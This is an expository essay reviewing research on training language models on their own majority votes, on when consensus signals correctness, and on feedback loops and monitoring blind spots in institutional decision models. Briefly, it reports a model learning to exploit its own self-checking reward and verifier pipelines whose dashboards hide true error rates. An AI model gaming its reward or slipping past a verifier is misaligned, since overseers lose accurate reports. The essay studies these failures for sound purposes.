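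*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of a model with this habit. The problem was to write 3 + 1/(3 + 1/(3 + 1/3)) as a fraction *m*/*n* and give *m* + *n*. The model, which had been trained on majority votes, correctly worked out 109/33 and the sum, 142. On the next line, it gave the answer as 0. If most of its other attempts also ended in 0, that answer would receive the full reward and 142 would receive none.

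The early gains are not universal either. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that a majority-vote reward produced lasting improvement only in models that had already received extra training in mathematics. One general model improved on science questions but collapsed after 500 steps, converging on a single output. Another model family improved when the researchers first trained it on worked solutions with explicit reasoning.

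Developers can delay or prevent collapse by making the votes harder to manipulate. Shafayat and colleagues took the majority answers from a fixed copy of the starting model, which kept training stable with similar results. Zhang and colleagues used a "teacher" model that slowly follows the one being trained. On a test of school mathematics, one model scored 64% after ordinary majority-vote training, 92% with the slow teacher and 85% after training on true answers. On a much harder test, training on true answers did best, at 21%, compared with 14% for the slow teacher and 9% for majority vote. Zhang and colleagues also tried taking the votes from a reworded version of each question, but training still collapsed on one of the two datasets for which they describe this method's stability.

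When a fixed teacher supplies the training answers, the model can't change them as it learns. This prevents runaway error but leaves the teacher's mistakes in place, which may be a good trade if the teacher is usually right. A small set of problems with known answers offers another safeguard. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of their problems, about 170, and used the known answers to stop training when the model's performance was close to its peak.

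### How much agreement is enough

Agreement among a model's answers often indicates that they are right. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) derives a condition under which agreement proves they are right.

Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability *P*, and no single wrong answer accounts for more than 1/*L* of the remaining 1 − *P*. If the most common answer is wrong, its share of all answers is at most (1 − *P*)/*L*, which is no more than 1/*L*. An answer with a share above 1/*L* must therefore be right.

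A share of 34% is enough if *L* is 3. If *L* is 1, all the mistakes may be the same wrong answer, so even complete agreement doesn't prove that an answer is correct.

This argument uses the share over unlimited attempts, which a small sample overstates. Suppose a model gives five different wrong answers, each 20% of the time, and never the right one. *L* is 5 and the threshold is 20%. In eight attempts, at least one answer must appear at least twice, a share of at least 25%, so a wrong answer would always pass the threshold and seem to be proven right.

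Khanbayov and Kurban measured *L* with charts. They generated data, drew each chart in eight styles, and asked three models questions whose answers a program could calculate from the data. Redrawing a chart does not change the correct answer, so any disagreement among a model's answers came from the model. In cases where the most common answer was wrong, the median *L* was between 1.33 and 1.50, which puts the threshold at 67–75%. Half of those cases had errors more concentrated than the median, so that threshold would not rule them all out. Calculating *L* also requires knowing the correct answers.

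Agreement still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When the majority answer was right for one question and wrong for another, agreement was higher for the right answer 86–91% of the time. Taking the majority of eight sampled answers also raised accuracy by about six percentage points compared with using one.

Training on the majority answer had the opposite effect. Khanbayov and Kurban trained one of the models on its own majority answers to 250 chart questions, and repeated the experiment five times. They then tested it on the chart types used in training and on two others.

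| Accuracy after training on majority answers | Charts of the types used in training | Charts of other types |
|---|---|---|
| Majority over eight drawings | Fell in all five runs, by 4–21 points | Fell in all five runs, by 10–27 points |
| A single drawing | Fell in three runs; rose by 1 point or less in two | Fell in all five runs, by 8–19 points |

On the other types of chart, the model's answers agreed with each other more in every run, even as they became less accurate. Training had made the answers more similar, which removes the variation in errors that makes agreement a sign of accuracy.

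The experiment used one model, one training setup and artificial charts. Khanbayov and Kurban cite earlier work in which a similar method, applied to ordinary images, improved results on nine benchmarks. Training on consensus can make a model worse, but these results don't show how often.

### Why wrong votes can still teach the right thing

The sharpening argument treats each problem separately, which implies that training on a wrong majority answer can only do harm. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that problems should not be studied separately, because each training step adds up the gradients from a whole batch and applies the total to one shared set of parameters. In a batch of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it.

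The effect of the mistakes in a batch then depends on whether they push the model in the same direction. If 100 mistaken labels each give a push of size 1, the total is about √100, or 10, when their directions are unrelated, and 100 when they are the same. Correct labels share a direction because what helps with one mathematics problem tends to help with others. As the batch grows, their combined push therefore outgrows that of unrelated errors, however common those errors are, but not that of errors that share a direction.

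The effect of completely random mistakes can be calculated exactly. If each reward *r* (0 or 1) has a chance ε of being flipped, its average value becomes *r*(1 − ε) + (1 − *r*)ε, which equals ε + (1 − 2ε)*r*. Training subtracts the average reward for each problem, which removes the constant ε. On average, the remaining push on the model has the right direction and 1 − 2ε of its original size. If 20% of rewards are flipped, the push is 60% as strong.

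Wilson and colleagues compared random mistakes with mistakes that followed a rule. The rule marked the longest correct solutions wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. The table shows how closely the direction in which the mistaken marks pushed the model matched the direction from true answers. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means an unrelated direction, and −1 means the opposite direction. The estimates can slightly exceed 1 by chance.

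| Share of rewards that were wrong | Mistakes at random | Mistakes that followed the rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Majority voting gave results similar to those in the middle column. It gave the wrong reward 7.5% of the time on the same solutions, and its match with the true direction was 0.997. The match was not distinguishable from 1 for any of the five models.

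This also lets a model correct mistakes, which sharpening alone would not. The starting model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in a standard test. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation in the votes would produce.

Training with true answers still worked better. On the full test of 500 problems, it raised the accuracy of the model's majority answer from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training with majority votes raised it to 77.2%. Wilson and colleagues also found that the errors in successive steps tended slightly to point the same way, so they built up a little faster than random errors would. Their analysis of training covers only 20 steps, whereas accuracy in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment peaked after 400–600 steps. Both results can hold if wrong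 votes mostly cancel out until the model arrives at an answer that wins every vote. That can happen quickly. When He and colleagues used aggressive training settings, three of the seven models they tested collapsed within 22 steps.

### When self-training helps

Self-training is most promising when a model already tends toward the right answer but gives it inconsistently, and when its mistakes differ from problem to problem. Rahman and colleagues' results with true-answer training fit this pattern. Models with strong preparation in a subject still improved when up to 70% of the answers were wrong, while others got worse at 50%.

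Training on a small set of problems can also be safe. He and colleagues trained their model for the same number of steps on sets of different sizes. It remained stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. They suggest that a model can memorize answers to a few problems without changing its general behavior. Shafayat and colleagues add that once all the attempts at a problem agree, they all get the same reward, so nothing is left to reinforce.

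In one test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the starting model's majority answer was almost always wrong. Training made the model settle on the wrong answers to those problems, yet its scores on two other mathematics tests improved. An institution that checked only the 32 problems, or only the other tests, would get a misleading picture of the training's effects.

Rewards that come from outside the model avoid the problem. A program can run code against tests, and a proof checker such as Lean can verify each step of a proof. He and colleagues point out that these checks don't become less reliable as the model improves, whereas a reward based on the model's confidence changes with the model. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), concludes that rewards become more open to correlated errors and exploitation as they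 depend less on independent evidence.

A model can improve by training on its own checks if checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In a study by He and colleagues, a model judged its own attempts at puzzles that ask for a calculation reaching a target number. Around step 200, its judgments became less accurate as it learned to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered and the model went on to solve more puzzles. A less capable version of the model succeeded with one wording of the checking instructions and failed with another.

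### From mathematics problems to case files

None of these experiments used an institution's records. They mostly trained fairly small models (up to about 8 billion parameters) on questions with definite answers. The zero-gradient argument and the 1/*L* threshold are mathematical, so they hold wherever their assumptions do. But the size and timing of the gains and collapses may not carry over at all to a bank or a visa office.

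The encouraging results are the least likely to transfer to decisions such as whether to grant a visa. A model can often solve a mathematics problem by reasoning more carefully, because everything it needs is in the question. But a visa file doesn't establish whether the applicant will go home. Judging files more consistently can remove random variation, as Goldberg's formulas did, but voting among a model's answers can't supply the missing fact, and no program can check the answer when the officer decides.

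Institutional errors also tend to follow a rule. Suppose 200 of 1,000 visa files carry the wrong label. If these are clerical slips scattered among all kinds of applicants, a model may still learn the right pattern, but more weakly. If all 200 are unjustified refusals of one nationality, they bias the model against that nationality, and adding more files with the same bias will not correct it. The selectors' prejudice at St George's was an error of this kind.

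The agreement threshold offers no protection for a yes-or-no decision. There is only one wrong answer, so every mistake gives that answer and *L* is always 1. If a model is run 100 times and recommends refusing an applicant every time, we can't conclude from the agreement that refusal is right. The same limit applies to a panel of officials, though their errors may coincide for different reasons.

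In Sumit and colleagues' experiment on confidence, which used one small model, the error rate among the most confident fifth of answers rose from 13% to 20% over five rounds. This suggests a practical danger for an office that might accept its model's most confident answers and send only the remaining cases to staff, because nobody would review the answers in that top fifth.

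## What the decision records alone can reveal

An institution can tell from its files how strongly its model influences the next model's training data, but not how many past decisions were right. The results of the usual ways of monitoring a model can keep improving while the decisions get worse.

### Two worlds with identical files

Suppose a visa office has decided 1,000 applications. It granted 700 visas, and border records show that 35 of those visitors overstayed. It refused the other 300 people, who stayed at home. Its files contain every applicant's details, the model's score, the decision and, for the 700 visitors, whether they left on time.

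If all 300 people the office refused would have overstayed, every refusal was right. If only 200 of them would have, a third of the refusals were wrong. The files are identical in both cases because nothing in them depends on what these people would have done.

Any statistic that the office computes from the files must therefore be the same in both worlds, although its decisions were right in 965 cases in the first and 865 in the second. No method that uses only the files can give the correct accuracy in both worlds (96.5% and 86.5%). A more sophisticated model has the same limit, because training it is also a computation on the files. More files of the same kind wouldn't help, since the same two worlds could exist with a million applications.

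Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this argument in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. To work out a model's accuracy on unlabeled cases, a developer must assume enough to determine how often each answer is the true one among cases with the same recorded facts. Anyone who knew those frequencies could also build the best possible model, so measuring accuracy is in general as hard as finding that model.

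The first world is implausible if outcomes are *missing at random*, meaning that among people with the same recorded facts, the office's decision gives no further information about what they would do. Under that assumption, if only 5% of admitted visitors with a certain job and travel history overstay, we should expect about 5% of the people refused with the same job and history to have done so, not all of them. The assumption fails if officers refuse people because of something they noticed in an interview and didn't write down.

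Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that this assumption, combined with overlap, determines which combinations of accuracy and fairness are possible. Overlap requires every kind of applicant to have some chance of an observed outcome. But researchers can't confirm the assumption from the files alone. *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations* (2021) cites a 2008 proof by Molenberghs and colleagues that every model with data missing at random has a counterpart that fits the observed data equally well but in which the data are not missing at random.

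A few conclusions need no assumption about what refused applicants would have done. Suppose an office granted visas to 60 of 100 applicants of a certain kind, and 55 of the 60 overstayed. Whatever the other 40 would have done, a rule that granted visas to all 100 would be wrong at least 55 times, while refusing all 100 would be wrong at most 45 times. Liu, Molinari and Velez develop a test of this sort, which can sometimes identify a rule that is more accurate for two groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. The test can't help with a kind of applicant the office has always refused.

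Otherwise the office needs different data, such as outcomes for some people it would normally refuse. Decisions by several officials who differ in strictness can also narrow the range of possible answers, as *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) shows.

### Why routine monitoring can be reassuring

Few teams can monitor accuracy directly. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reports on seven sessions with practitioners. Teams in six of them tracked changes in the overall pattern of predictions, but teams in only three tracked accuracy, and only when feedback was available. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of monitoring practice, reports that developers rely heavily on proxies because true answers may arrive late or never. Only two of the sources it reviewed included monitoring for changes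 in the relationship between the facts of a case and its outcome.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) found that 53% of the public AI incidents it could verify were silent. It notes that a system can pass the standard checks on speed, availability and error messages while giving systematically wrong answers to one group of users.

Developers usually test a model on held-out records, which they keep out of its training. This shows whether the model has merely memorized its examples, but it doesn't reliably measure accuracy if the model also influenced the held-out labels. Suppose officials who work alone are right 85% of the time, the model is right 80% of the time, and the two agree on 85% of cases. The officials then begin to accept the model's recommendation on some files without reading them.

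| Files accepted without reading | Agreement with the model | Overrides | Accuracy of final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 15% | 85% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 7.5% | 82.5% |
| 90% | 98.5% | 1.5% | 80.5% |

Agreement rises by 13.5 points while accuracy falls by 4.5. The override rate, the share of cases in which an official rejects the recommendation, falls from 15% to 1.5%. A manager could take the rise in agreement and the drop in overrides as evidence that the model has earned the staff's trust, because a real improvement in the model would produce the same two changes.

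Checking new records for consistency with old ones can further entrench errors. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that save their conclusions as notes and consult them later. When false notes already outnumbered true ones, a rule that admitted only notes consistent with the existing ones helped the false majority, and 99.3% of the stored notes ended up false with every model tested. Labeling each note with its origin made no difference unless the label correlated with whether the note was true.

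*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) describes two kinds of drift alarm, which detect changes in the data. The first tracks the model's error rate and needs labels. If a feedback loop makes the labels match the predictions more closely, the measured error falls and the alarm doesn't go off. The second compares the distributions of new and old data, so it needs no labels. However, it can react to harmless changes, and it can't detect a wrong rule that a feedback loop has already settled on.

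Even a real change in the data may not show whether a model has become less accurate. Suppose a model predicts default for anyone with high debts. Half of past borrowers defaulted, and 80% of the defaulters and 40% of the others had high debts, so the model was wrong 30% of the time. The share of applicants with high debts then rises from 60% to 76%. If people with a given level of debt default as often as before, the model is now wrong about 31% of the time. But if a recession has made default more common, and defaulters and other borrowers each have high debts as often as before, it is wrong only 22% of the time. The new applications look the same in both cases. Garg and colleagues use this kind of example to show that no method of estimating accuracy without labels works in every situation.

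Their own method sets a confidence threshold on cases with known answers, so that the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy. It then estimates accuracy on new cases as the share above that threshold. In tests on standard datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But if an institution kept an old threshold while self-training made its model more confident, the estimate would rise even if accuracy did not. If the institution reset the threshold using past decisions as the known answers, the method would estimate the model's agreement with the institution's decisions rather than its accuracy.

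*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents another method, which uses disagreement between models to detect deterioration after deployment. It worked well on standard benchmarks and a large set of hospital data. But it may miss an error that was in the labels from the start, because such an error is not a deterioration and models trained on the same faulty labels may all reproduce it.

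**Calibration and ranking.** In medicine, a harmful model can look better after deployment than before. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with advanced cancer. It treats only the patients whom a model expects to live longest, and these are the patients with slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

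In an invented example, half the patients have slow-growing tumors, and 60% of them live six months with treatment. Among patients with fast-growing tumors, 40% live six months with treatment and 20% without it. When the hospital treats everyone, average survival is 50%, and the model's predictions of 60% and 40% are perfectly calibrated. Its AUC, the ranking measure used earlier for credit models, is 0.60 (counting ties as half). Once the hospital follows the model and stops treating fast-growing tumors, average survival falls to 40%, but the AUC rises to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups.

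Checking calibration reveals a problem at first, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors but only 20% survive. If the hospital then retrains the model on the new records, the prediction becomes 20% and the calibration is perfect again. Those records include no treated patients with fast-growing tumors, so they contain no evidence that treatment would help, and the error is entrenched.

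Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, without retraining, using it made no difference to outcomes, either because treatment did not change or because the change had no effect. A loss of calibration can therefore be a sign that the model helped. If a model correctly warns of heart attacks and doctors prevent them, its predictions will turn out too high and its AUC may fall. A hospital that relied on those measures might withdraw a model that was saving lives. The proofs assume a simple setting with two kinds of patients and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one.

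### A dashboard that showed 4.6% error when the truth was 24.9%

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studies a common way to save money on AI. A cheap model, the student, answers every question, and a second model, the verifier, accepts or rejects each answer. Accepted answers go to the user, and a more capable model, the teacher, replaces each rejected answer. Developers can then train the student on the replacements, hoping it will need fewer in the next round.

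Only rejected answers lead to corrections, and only corrections enter the training pool. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer, the user receives it as though it were right, and the student never gets a correct version to learn from. A lender that learns only from the loans it makes similarly lacks evidence about the applicants it turned down, but here the missing evidence is about the answers the system approved.

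The researchers simulated this with a task that had ten possible answers and a known right answer for every case. The verifier accepted every answer in a fixed "blind region" that contained 70% of cases. Elsewhere, it computed its own answer and accepted only a match. The teacher always gave the right answer. The student trained for eight rounds on a growing pool of corrections, and the researchers repeated the experiment 20 times. The "dashboard" was the share of delivered answers that the verifier rejected on a second check.

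| How the student learned | Student's errors | Errors that reached users | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training (frozen) | 43.8% | 33.4% | 4.8% |
| From the teacher's corrections | 30.4% | 24.9% | 4.6% |
| From the corrections and its own accepted answers | 35.6% | 29.6% | 4.5% |
| From every case, with a perfect verifier | 24.8% | 0% | 0% |

The dashboard gave almost the same reading for the three systems with the faulty verifier, although their true error rates differed by up to 8.5 points. The verifier could not reject an answer it had already accepted, so the dashboard counted every real error as correct. The 4.6% that the verifier rejected must all have been correct answers from the teacher.

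Training on the corrections reduced the errors that reached users by about a quarter, because what the student learned elsewhere also helped in the blind region. But the errors the verifier caught fell by almost half, from 10.3% of all cases to 5.5%. An institution that watched only the number of rejections would overestimate the improvement, and an office that relies on a falling override rate can make the same mistake.

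The simulation doesn't show how large the problem is in practice, since the researchers chose the size of the blind region. They acknowledge that a lasting error follows almost automatically from that choice. Their experiment with real language models is stronger evidence on this point. It used a fairly small student, Qwen2.5-7B, and a cheap OpenAI model as verifier, on school mathematics problems with known answers. Training made the student worse, but the error rate on the dashboard stayed near 3% while the true rate among delivered answers ranged from 14% to 32%. This was a single training run, but the gap was far too large to be due to chance.

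In separate tests without any training, the verifier accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a very small student and 55% of those from a much larger one, whose mistakes were more convincing. A stronger verifier cut the share to about 5% on harder problems. But it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, which removed much of the saving.

### Measuring the model's influence on its own data

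An institution that can't measure its accuracy may still be able to measure feedback. In Hardt's formula for retraining, each new prediction combines a part that does not depend on the model, written here as *s*, with β times the previous prediction. Two successive rounds without a regularization penalty give

*f*ₜ₊₁ = *s* + β*f*ₜ

*f*ₜ₊₂ = *s* + β*f*ₜ₊₁.

Subtracting the first line from the second removes *s*:

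*f*ₜ₊₂ − *f*ₜ₊₁ = β(*f*ₜ₊₁ − *f*ₜ).

The ratio of the two changes is therefore β, the strength of the feedback. Suppose three successive models predict 0.2, 0.34 and 0.438 for the same case. The changes are 0.14 and 0.098, so β is 0.098/0.14, or 0.7. The part that does not depend on the model is 0.34 − 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.2, and the predictions will settle at 0.2/(1 − 0.7), or 0.667. The institution can work this out after two rounds of retraining instead of waiting for the predictions to settle. If training includes a penalty δ, β is the ratio multiplied by 1 + δ.

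With many cases, the institution can multiply each case's two changes together, add up the products, and divide the total by the sum of the squared first changes. If feedback may be stronger for some cases than others, it can calculate a separate ratio for each case.

The method fails if conditions change between rounds. Suppose there is no feedback, but a worsening economy raises the default rate from 20% to 30% and then 40%. Successive models predict 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so the ratio of the changes is 1, which looks like very strong feedback. Hardt shows that when conditions vary, the ratio isolates β only with further assumptions about how they vary.

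The method also needs changes large enough to measure. In the example with β = 0.7, the prediction changes by 0.14 at first but only by about 0.004 ten rounds later. Sampling error could easily exceed that, so the method works best soon after deployment. If the predictions have stopped changing, the ratio is zero divided by zero and can't be calculated.

Most importantly, the method isolates only the model's influence, so any standing bias stays mixed in with everything else. At the imaginary university whose readers deducted 0.03 from one group's scores in every round, the predictions for an applicant with full merit in that group, starting from 0, are 0.17, 0.289 and 0.3723. The ratio is again 0.7, and the method recovers 0.17 as the part that does not depend on the model, but the calculation cannot show that this part would have been 0.2 without the deduction.

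A small experiment can distinguish feedback from outside trends. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) proposes adding a little random noise to a model's predictions and checking whether it affects the next ones. For example, a video platform could raise its prediction by 0.01 for a random half of its videos and lower it by 0.01 for the rest. If the next predictions for the two halves differ by 0.014 on average, β is 0.014/0.02, or 0.7. An outside trend would not change this difference because it would affect both halves equally.

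The method doesn't require anyone to know how the feedback occurs, which is useful in a company where many models supply data to one another. But it may need a lot of data. In the simplest version, the typical error in the estimate of β is the ratio of the predictions' natural variation to the size of the noise, divided by the square root of the number of cases. If that ratio is 20, 10,000 cases give a typical error of 0.2, and a million give 0.02. Adjusting for each case's current prediction makes the estimate more precise.

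Wager and colleagues tested the method on about 100,000 records from a search engine. They fit the predictive model on half of the records and added artificial feedback to the other half. The method recovered the general shape of that feedback. It would be harder to use in a visa office, where feedback may arise only when a score crosses a cutoff. A small random change to the score would then reveal feedback only for applicants close to that cutoff.

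### Detecting drift that predictions cause

Predictions can also change which cases an institution receives. If a lender approves people with certain characteristics, more people like them may apply. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to distinguish this *performative drift* from other changes in a stream of cases.

The CheckerBoard method temporarily replaces the model with an arbitrary pattern of decisions. A lender might approve everyone in the upper half of the income range and refuse everyone in the lower half for 1,000 applications, then reverse the rule for the next 1,000, and so on. If approval attracts similar applicants, the share of applicants from each half should rise while the lender approves that half and fall while it doesn't. An outside trend is unlikely to reverse on the same schedule. The method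 measures the mix of cases at the start and end of each period and uses a statistical test to check whether the changes follow the pattern.

The researchers tested the method on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, with 50 runs for each setting. Longer periods made detection more likely because feedback had more time to build up. Sudden outside changes did little harm unless they came more often than the rule reversed. When there was no feedback, the method raised a false alarm in 0–20% of runs, depending on the setting.

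No real dataset with known performative drift existed, so the researchers added artificial feedback to three real datasets. Detection of the drift was nearly perfect in the loan application and water quality data, except when the feedback was very weak. It failed in the credit card fraud data, apparently because only 0.17% of the transactions were fraudulent.

They also tested two ordinary drift alarms, each paired with a simple model that predicted using a cutoff. ADWIN, which monitors the data for changes, detected all but the weakest feedback and did better than CheckerBoard, but it could not identify the cause. DDM, which monitors the error rate for increases, never raised an alarm because the feedback lowered the measured error.

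CheckerBoard became less effective when the cutoff model handled even a quarter of the cases, because that model quickly brought the stream to a stable state, leaving no drift to detect. An institution would therefore have to run the test early. It would also have to make some decisions it knew were probably wrong, which might be acceptable for video recommendations but hardly for visa decisions.

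Detecting performative drift doesn't show that it is harmful. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a hospital triage system that changes which patients arrive but not how symptoms relate to illnesses.

### Staggered deployment and frozen models

An institution can measure how a model changes its decisions by introducing it in some offices before others. Suppose a visa service gives a model to a random half of its offices, and refusals rise to 30% there but stay at 24% elsewhere. If there are enough offices to rule out chance, the service can conclude that the model causes about six extra refusals per 100 applications. It can't conclude that those refusals are wrong, because the model may have identified people who would have overstayed.

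The comparison is more informative when the institution can see the outcome whatever it decides. A hospital, for example, can track survival in both treated and untreated patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend randomly choosing which caregivers have access to a model and comparing their patients' average outcomes. In the radiotherapy example, this would reveal the fall in survival from 50% to 40% that the AUC did not show. Comparing survival before and after deployment could also reveal it, but other changes in treatment over the same period could distort the result.

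Staggered deployment can also make it possible to estimate feedback when conditions change. Hardt proves that if two loops face the same changing conditions but start with different models, the gap between their predictions depends only on the feedback. Suppose β is 0.7, and the northern office starts with a prediction of 0 and the southern office with 1. Suppose also that the part of the label that does not depend on the model is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 in three successive rounds.

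| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.408 |
| South | 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.751 |
| Gap | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.343 |

The northern figures alone would give a ratio of −0.13, which has the wrong sign. The gap between the two offices shrinks to 0.7 times its previous size in every round, which is the correct ratio. This comparison works only if each office trains on its own records and both respond to predictions in the same way. It fails if they pool their data, as the Los Angeles police divisions in effect did by alternating between two kinds of map. It also can't reveal a bias that both offices share, because that bias cancels out.

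Another option is to keep an earlier model frozen and run it on new cases alongside its successors. Where the two disagree, staff can see how retraining has changed the rule and which applicants it affects. In the experiment by Rajput and colleagues, the error rate among delivered answers stayed near 13% with a frozen student but rose as high as 32% with the retrained one, which showed that retraining had caused the increase. The researchers could measure these error rates because they had the right answers. Without those, they would have seen only that the two students disagreed.

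Scoring the current model and one frozen before deployment against new records would not show which is better, because those records are biased toward the model in use. In the example that settles at 0.667, the average label would be 0.2 without any model's influence, and the frozen model would predict 0.2. Once the loop has settled, the average label is 0.667, so the current model appears perfect and the frozen one appears to be off by 0.467.

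The comparison is cleaner if some offices keep using a frozen model. The model still influences the records there, but it isn't retrained on them. If refusals keep rising in offices that retrain their models but not in similar offices that don't, retraining is probably the cause.

### Warning signs and innocent explanations

| Warning sign | How the loop could cause it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
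| Officials override the model less often | They have stopped examining the files | The model has improved, or the cases have become easier |
| Agreement with held-out records rises | The recorded decisions increasingly copy the model | Clearer rules have made officials more consistent |
| Calibration fails after deployment and returns after retraining | The model changed the outcomes, and its successor learned the changed outcomes as normal | Staff used the predictions to prevent harm, or outside conditions changed |
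| One group's refusal rate rises with each retraining | Earlier refusals raise the group's predicted risk | The mix of applicants in that group has changed |
| Successive changes in the predictions keep a steady ratio | Each model learns partly from the effects of the last | An outside trend is moving at a steady pace |
| The current model beats a frozen one on new records | The current model helped produce those records | The frozen model is out of date |

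## Using differences between decision-makers

When nobody can observe the right answers, disagreements between decision-makers can provide some of the missing evidence. If two officials give opposite yes-or-no answers about the same case, one must be wrong. If two officials handle similar groups of applicants and one approves more, that official's files contain outcomes that the other's lack.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

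Suppose three raters answer yes or no about the same cases without consulting one another. Their accuracies are *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃. Assume that each rater is equally accurate on true yeses and true noes, and that one rater's mistake on a case makes the others no more likely to get it wrong. Raters 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂).

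Let *q*₁₂ be twice this agreement minus 1. Multiplying out gives

*q*₁₂ = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1).

The other two pairs have the same form. In *q*₁₂*q*₁₃/*q*₂₃, the factors for raters 2 and 3 cancel, leaving (2*a*₁ − 1)². Therefore

*a*₁ = (1 + √(*q*₁₂*q*₁₃/*q*₂₃))/2.

If every pair agrees on 68% of cases, each *q* is 0.36 and each rater's accuracy is 80%. The raters don't have to be equally accurate. If the three pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of cases, their accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%.

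Taking the positive square root assumes that the rater is right more often than wrong. If the three raters were each right only 20% of the time, each pair would also agree on 68% of cases, so evidence for this assumption has to come from outside the files.

In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a more general method and applied it to doctors' assessments of patients. The method allows for each rater making different kinds of mistakes at different rates. It estimates the probable right answers, uses them to estimate each rater's error rates, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. A year later Hui and Walter showed that two diagnostic tests are enough to estimate error rates if doctors use both tests in two populations with different rates of disease, and each test has the same error rates in both populations.

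This can work because the data supply as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. Two tests have four possible pairs of results, whose shares must add up to 1, so each population supplies three independent numbers and two populations supply six. The six unknowns are the share of people with the disease in each population and two error rates for each test. But that leaves no additional numbers to test the assumption that the tests' errors are independent. The estimates can fit the data perfectly even if that assumption is false, so a good fit is not evidence of independence.

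### When raters copy the same source

Suppose three raters copy their answers from one source, with occasional slips, and each pair agrees on 95% of cases. Each *q* is then 0.9, and the formula gives an accuracy of about 97%. That figure is how accurately the raters copy the source. It would be the same if the source were right only 60% of the time, although the raters' true accuracy would then also be about 60%. Adding more raters who copy the same source would not expose the problem, because their slips are independent.

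Officials can come to decide cases the same way without intending to, perhaps because they all see the same model's recommendation or learn the same mistaken reading of a rule.

If only some raters share errors, the formula can overrate them and underrate the rest. Suppose three raters are each 80% accurate. The first two had the same training and agree on 90% of cases, while the third errs independently and agrees with each of them on 68%. The formula estimates accuracy at 95% for the first two and 70% for the third. An institution that trusted these estimates might dismiss the only rater whose mistakes differed from the others'.

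### Language models share mistakes

Different AI models may not be independent raters, because they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this with two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In the other, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some overlap is natural because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But wrong answers overlapped more between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

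Shared errors also distort the results when one model grades another. Suppose a grader gets 80 of 100 questions right and a weaker model gets 60 right. If the weaker model gives the same wrong answer on all 20 questions that the grader gets wrong, the grader will mark 80 of the weaker model's answers correct. Kim and colleagues found that graders consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

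More recent studies have found similar overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Weaker models may account for part of that gap, and finding the best model required an answer key. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the votes didn't show which one.

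*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1–0.3. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from different questions and because any forecasters tend to err together when something unlikely happens.

A correlation that high leaves little to gain from averaging. If *n* forecasters are equally good and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the average squared error of their combined forecast is *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n* times that of a single forecaster. For three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77, this factor is 0.85, so the typical error falls by only 8%. With a correlation of 0.2, it would fall by 32%.

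The same problem affects repeated answers from one model, and reasoning can make it worse. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two sizes of Qwen3, an open model that can answer with or without first writing out its reasoning, in both modes. The parameters are the same in both modes, so differences in training can't explain the results. Each model answered every question eight times. On all five tests and at both sizes, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. On a science test with four options, for example, the smaller model's wrong answers matched 65% of the time without reasoning and 77% with it.

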